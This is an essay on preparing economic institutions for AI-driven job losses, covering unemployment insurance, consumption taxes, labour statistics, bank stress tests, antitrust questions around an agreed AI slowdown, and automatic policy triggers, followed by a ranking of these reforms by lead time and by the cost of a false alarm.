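The pandemic showed how badly state unemployment insurance systems cope with a sudden shock. In a single week in spring 2020, Americans filed more than six million new claims, compared with a previous record of 695,000. Anthropic's *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) recounts that many states' old computer systems buckled, took months to deliver emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly. The Government Accountability Office later estimated fraud alone at $100 billion to $135 billion. Congress added a flat $600 to everyone's weekly benefit, partly because many states' computers could not calculate a percentage of each person's former pay. About two-thirds of recipients then got more than they had earned at work.

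AI would probably eliminate jobs more gradually than the lockdowns did, so the weekly peak in claims might be lower, but people could need benefits for much longer. New computer systems take years to build. California planned to spend about five years and $1.2 billion replacing its system.

Anthropic's review found that traditional government retraining programmes have an uneven record, while shorter courses tied to particular employers and industries have raised participants' incomes significantly. Even so, 71.8% of economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues supported retraining for workers affected by AI, compared with 37.4% for a universal basic income and 13.7% for a job guarantee.

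Wage insurance has some of the best American results. It pays displaced workers part of the difference in pay if they accept a lower-paid job. Karger and colleagues cite a study of one federal programme that shortened unemployment by almost four months on average, raised total earnings by more than $18,000, and paid for itself. However, Anthropic notes that studies in Canada and Germany were less encouraging.

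Anthropic cites research on the 2008 recession and the pandemic that found longer unemployment benefits did little to discourage people from looking for work, which is the effect critics warn about. The problem with retraining is that nobody knows which jobs will last. A two-year course that starts now will finish at the end of 2028, and if the early forecasts are right, AI may already be able to do the work by then.

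### Taxes that depend on wages

Most federal revenue comes from people's pay. In 2024 the federal government collected about $4.9 trillion, including $1.7 trillion from payroll taxes and $2.4 trillion from individual income tax. Americans earned about $12.4 trillion in wages and salaries that year. If employers replaced 5% of their workers with AI, about 8 million people would lose their jobs and wage income would fall by 5%, or $620 billion. The table assumes that these workers earned average pay, that two-thirds of income tax comes from wages, and that half of the workers who lose their jobs claim unemployment benefits for 26 weeks.

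| Effect on the public finances | Calculation | Amount per year |
|---|---|---|
| Lost payroll taxes | 5% of $1.7 trillion | −$85 billion |
| Lost income tax | 5% of two-thirds of $2.4 trillion | −$80 billion |
| Added unemployment benefits | 4 million people × $450 × 26 weeks | −$47 billion |
| **Total before any offset** | | **−$212 billion** |
| Added corporate tax | 14% of $620 billion | +$87 billion |
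| **Net effect** | | **−$125 billion** |

The total before any offset is about 12% of the 2024 federal deficit of $1.8 trillion. The corporate tax row assumes all lost wages become profits for American companies. The official rate is 21%, but deductions usually lower what companies pay, so the example uses 14%. If companies used the savings to lower prices, there would be less profit to tax. Social Security would lose money even if profits rose, because it depends on payroll taxes.

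A country that can borrow can manage a 5% fall, but a much larger fall would require other taxes. *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2025) proposes a response in two stages. In the first, when AI begins to displace human labour, governments would rely mainly on taxing consumption, since people still spend money even if it no longer comes from wages. American households spent roughly $20 trillion in 2024, and in the example, a tax of about 1.7% on half of that spending would replace the lost payroll and income taxes.

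The later stage begins if autonomous AI systems produce most economic value and use a growing share of resources themselves, for example to build more data centres. Human consumption would then be too small a part of the economy to tax. Korinek and Lockwood compare taxing such systems to harvesting. If AI capital grows by 20% a year, taking $10 billion from it now leaves it about $62 billion smaller in ten years. The right tax rate therefore depends on how much people value money now over money later.

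Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, would not tax all AI use in the meantime. They distinguish final services from productive investment. An AI that entertains someone at home provides a final service, whereas one that designs machine parts helps produce something else, and taxing that use would make production less efficient. This is a problem for proposals to tax AI use by the token, because tokens are the same for both uses.

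Muresianu, of the Tax Foundation think tank, objects to designing taxes for "outlandish" AI scenarios. But he wants to shift taxation towards consumption, and thinks this is justified however AI develops. People with very different expectations of AI can therefore support the same reform. The usual objection to consumption taxes is that poorer households spend a larger share of their income, so the tax burdens them more unless the government gives some of the money back.

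Australia's experience suggests that agreeing on a new tax takes longer than setting up its collection. The government considered a broad consumption tax in 1985. A later government published its plan for a goods and services tax in August 1998 and began collecting the tax in July 2000, 15 years after the idea was first considered.

### Labour statistics

Official statistics depend on jobs changing slowly enough for surveys to keep up. The American unemployment rate usually comes out within about a week of the end of the month, but it does not show why people are out of work or which of their tasks AI now does. It also leaves out anyone who has stopped looking for a job.

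More detailed figures take longer. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes employment by occupation once a year, combining six half-yearly surveys collected over three years. If employment of paralegals fell by 30% just before the last survey, a simple average of the six would fall by only 5%. The bureau's methods partly correct for this, but a sudden change in a small occupation is still hard to see. Even the count of total jobs can be wrong for months. In September 2025 the bureau estimated that it had overcounted jobs in March by 911,000.

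Researchers have therefore turned to data from AI companies. One source is the Anthropic Economic Index, although Anthropic admits that one company's data cannot represent the whole economy. In July 2026 Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued from the available data that AI had caused no material rise in American unemployment (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's head of economics just explained*). Anthropic's chief executive has repeatedly warned of large future job losses, so McCrory had no obvious commercial reason to say this, though his finding covers only the present.

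Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to report how customers use their models and how this affects workers. It also wants a small government unit to track AI across the economy, industry by industry. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced in November 2025 would require large companies to report layoffs caused by AI. Those reports would have the same weakness as existing layoff counts, which is that they depend on companies' own explanations.

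The main objections are the cost to businesses and the risk to privacy. Both seem modest if the government mostly adds questions to surveys it already runs. Testing a new question and collecting enough answers to establish a trend takes perhaps two or three years. Nobody can collect the missing answers later, so a government that waits until unemployment rises will have nothing to compare the new figures with.

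### Central banks and financial supervisors

Central banks usually treat high unemployment as a sign that people and firms are spending too little. They cut interest rates, firms borrow and hire, and unemployment falls. But if firms are replacing workers with agents while output grows, lower rates may lead them to buy more computing power instead of hiring people. Banks also rely on continued demand for human workers when they give a lawyer a 30-year mortgage, because they expect the lawyer's salary to continue.

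The financial system is exposed to AI through loans and share prices, as well as through hacking. In December 2025 the Bank of England cited industry estimates that companies could spend more than $5 trillion on AI infrastructure over five years. It expected about half the money to come from outside the companies, mostly as debt. In October 2025 the economist Gita Gopinath estimated that a fall in share prices like the one after the dot-com boom would cost American households about $20 trillion.

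If AI progresses more slowly than investors expect, some loans to data centres will go unpaid and AI shares will fall. Faster progress could hurt lenders too. Suppose a company borrows $4 billion to buy $6 billion of chips and repays the loan evenly over five years. After three years it still owes $1.6 billion. If the chips lose their value steadily over six years, they will then be worth $3 billion, enough to cover the debt, but if better chips have made them worthless, the lender will have no collateral left. So far, though, the shortage of chips has made even old ones more expensive to rent.

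Faster progress would also threaten loans to businesses that AI replaces, such as software firms and call centres, and loans to their employees. A supervisor who tests banks only against a crash in AI shares would miss these losses.

Within about a year, supervisors can add both scenarios to their regular stress tests, which estimate how much banks would lose in a crisis. If the tests show a problem, supervisors can require banks to hold more capital, generally with up to 12 months' notice. Private credit funds and other lenders outside the banking system are harder to supervise, and closer supervision could require new laws.

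The case for caution is that supervisors are bad at timing booms. Alan Greenspan, then head of the Federal Reserve, raised the possibility of "irrational exuberance" in December 1996. American share prices then roughly doubled before peaking in 2000. A supervisor who had forced banks to cut lending in 1996 would have slowed the economy for more than three years before share prices fell. A stress test avoids most of this harm because it need not restrict lending unless it finds a serious weakness.

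### Competition authorities and the dispute over a slowdown

Competition law assumes that customers benefit when companies race to improve their products. In September 2026, the leaders of the companies racing to improve AI said that the race was going too fast. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower improvement in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. According to *Dario Is Right* (Grech, 2026), the essay proposed giving outside evaluators the same access as employees, coordinating among AI companies in democratic countries, and eventually reaching a global agreement that included China.

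Companies that want to slow down together face a legal difficulty. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Any company may slow down alone, but it would risk losing customers to rivals that didn't. Amodei therefore asked the government for a narrow waiver covering certain conversations about safety.

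*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that two days after the essay appeared, Sam Altman said OpenAI had not waited for a waiver. A day later, OpenAI's policy chief confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. On 18 September, four subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, seeking triple damages and an order to stop the alleged agreement. In their complaint, they treat the essay as an offer and the other leaders' replies as acceptance, and they cite the waiver request as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk.

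The subscribers do not dispute that the safety concerns are real. They argue that an agreed slowdown makes their subscriptions less valuable and that each company should be accountable for its own safety (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Public statements of support are weaker evidence than a signed contract, and a court would still have to decide whether the statements amount to an agreement.

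The government was unsympathetic to the companies. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in a personal capacity that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies seeking both regulation and antitrust exemptions (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* described the exemption that companies sought from Congress and regulators as broad, though Amodei had asked only for a narrow one. Lina Khan, a former FTC chair, rejected self-regulation and called on Congress to act (ABC News, 2026, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*).

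Some critics accept that AI is dangerous but distrust the people proposing to slow it down. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was ahead of its rivals when Amodei proposed a slowdown. An equal slowdown benefits the leader because its rivals have less chance to catch up. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an exemption a ruse.

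Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an antitrust exemption but wanted guidance from the authorities. Courts can already weigh an agreement's harm to competition against its benefits to competition, but safety may not count as such a benefit. One expert cited a 1978 case in which an engineers' society argued that it had banned competitive bidding because low prices could lead to dangerous buildings, and the Supreme Court rejected that defence. Sharing test results is therefore much easier to defend than agreeing on release dates. The lawyer Evan Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, thinks existing routes already allow more joint safety work than the debate suggests.

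The guidance the experts favour could include a business review letter, in which the Department of Justice tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. A letter can take months rather than years, but it doesn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress could reliably protect an agreed slowdown from such lawsuits. Waiting for the courts would take even longer than passing a law if the case resembled the government's suit over Google's search business, which began in October 2020 and led to a ruling on remedies in September 2025.

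An antitrust exemption would let AI companies agree to slow down. If AI turned out to be less dangerous than the companies feared, customers would have paid more for worse products, and patients might have waited longer for new medicines. But if the forecasts of early arrival are right and the companies can't make an agreement, they could build AI they can't control because none of them dared to slow down alone.

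### Policies that wait for a trigger

Governments can prepare for job losses without predicting when they will happen. They can pass a law now that takes effect only when an indicator, such as the unemployment rate, reaches a certain level. The United States has done this since 1970 with Extended Benefits, which lengthens unemployment insurance in states where unemployment is high. AI companies and others have proposed similar policies:

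| Proposal | Trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | About 10% unemployment | Longer unemployment insurance, payments for basic needs, and possibly rules that slow the replacement of workers |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Unemployment above historical peaks | Long-term income support, and perhaps new taxes and a basic income |
| OpenAI, 2026 | Disruption from AI above thresholds still to be defined | Cash, training and wage insurance |
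| International Monetary Fund (IMF), 2020 | A rise in unemployment past a threshold | Temporary cash payments to households short of money |

The IMF designed its proposal for ordinary recessions. Anthropic also has policies for about 5% unemployment, but it wants to start some of them immediately. One of these is an investment account for every American. A thousand dollars growing at 5% a year becomes about $2,650 after 20 years but only about $1,100 after two, so an account opened when jobs are already disappearing would help little. Unemployment was 4.3% when Anthropic published these proposals, according to Fortune (2026), and had fallen to 4.0% by November.

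A trigger lets people agree on a policy even if they disagree about when it will be needed. Suppose a benefit programme would cost $2 billion to prepare and $100 billion a year to run. Someone who sees a 5% chance of mass unemployment in a given year would object to running it permanently, since the money would probably be wasted. If the programme runs only when mass unemployment occurs, that person expects to spend $5 billion a year after the initial $2 billion. Someone who sees an 80% chance expects to spend $80 billion a year, but also expects people to need it.

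This works only if the government can act quickly once the trigger is reached. A state can't keep a legal promise to make payments within a month if its computers need five years of work. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* similarly recommends that governments get existing programmes working at scale before adding automatic support.

Triggers can fail even when the computers work. If 8 million people lost their jobs, as in the tax example, unemployment would rise from 4% to almost 9%, still below Anthropic's 10% trigger. If half of them gave up looking for work, the official rate would reach only about 6.5%. Windfall Trust's *The AI labs measure how AI impacts work and suggest solutions* suggests that hiring and labour force participation might be better indicators, because companies often stop hiring before they dismiss anyone. Anthropic also recommends watching participation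 and wages, but keeps unemployment as the main trigger.

A badly designed formula can also end benefits while people still need them. Under one rule, a state offers Extended Benefits only when at least 5% of insured workers are claiming unemployment benefits and that rate is at least 20% above its average for the same period in the previous two years. If a state's rate jumps from 3% to 6% and stays there, the extension ends after about two years because the average has also risen to 6%. States can choose other rules, but a formula designed for recessions could fail if AI permanently reduces the need for workers.

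Automatic triggers can also give false alarms. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed sending payments automatically when the three-month average unemployment rate rises half a percentage point above its low of the past year. Unemployment crossed that threshold in July 2024, so payments would have gone out, but no recession followed. A false alarm does limited damage if the policy is a temporary payment, but much more if it is a tax on AI or a limit on replacing workers.

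Another difficulty with OpenAI's proposal is that its trigger is disruption caused by AI, which existing statistics can't separate from disruption with other causes. Support for particular industries would require officials to decide who lost work because of AI. Searchlight Institute's *Will OpenAI keep its promise to 'Keep People First?'* compares this with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme for workers displaced by foreign trade, whose strict rules excluded many people. It makes more sense to give income support to everyone who is unemployed, whatever the cause.

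Politicians can also interfere with economic statistics. In August 2025 President Trump dismissed the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics hours after a weak jobs report. A government that would have to pay billions of dollars if unemployment rose by a tenth of a point would have even more reason to pressure statisticians.

### Ranking the five institutions

The rule for ordering industries gives priority to those with long lead times. A reform that has little downside if AI progress disappoints can also start with less evidence, so the table ranks institutions by both lead time and downside. The lead times are rough estimates.

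| Institution | Lead time | Rank by lead time (1 = longest) | Cost of a false alarm | Rank by false alarm (1 = cheapest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour statistics | 2 to 3 years | 3 | Some survey costs; the data remain useful | 1 |
| Financial supervision | About 1 year for new stress tests | 4 | Low for tests, higher if banks have to cut lending | 2 |
| Unemployment insurance | About 5 years for new computer systems | 2 | Billions of dollars, but the systems also help in ordinary recessions | 3 |
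| Taxation | 2 years after a decision, possibly 15 including the politics | 1 | High, since a new tax affects the whole economy | 4 |
| Competition law | Months for guidance, years for an exemption | 5 | Very high if companies use an exemption to protect their profits | 5 |

Unemployment insurance should come first. Preparing it would take about five years, millions of people could depend on it, and upgrading its computers would be worthwhile even if AI never caused mass unemployment. Work on labour statistics should start at the same time, because it costs little and the triggers for other policies depend on those statistics. Financial supervisors can include AI in their next stress tests without waiting for either.

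Taxation has the longest lead time, but introducing a new tax that proves unnecessary would be costly, so governments should design the tax before deciding whether to collect it. They could draft a consumption tax, work out how to compensate poorer households and choose its starting rate. This would cost little and might shorten the process by several years.

Competition law ranks last on both measures, but under the early forecast its preparation can't wait until the others are finished. The AI Futures Project expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If companies spent the year before that trying to find out whether they were allowed to discuss a slowdown, it could be too late to arrange one. The authorities could start with guidance on sharing safety tests, which is quick to issue and easy to withdraw. Congress could then consider a temporary exemption that would let companies agree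 to slow development once independent evaluators decided the danger was great enough.
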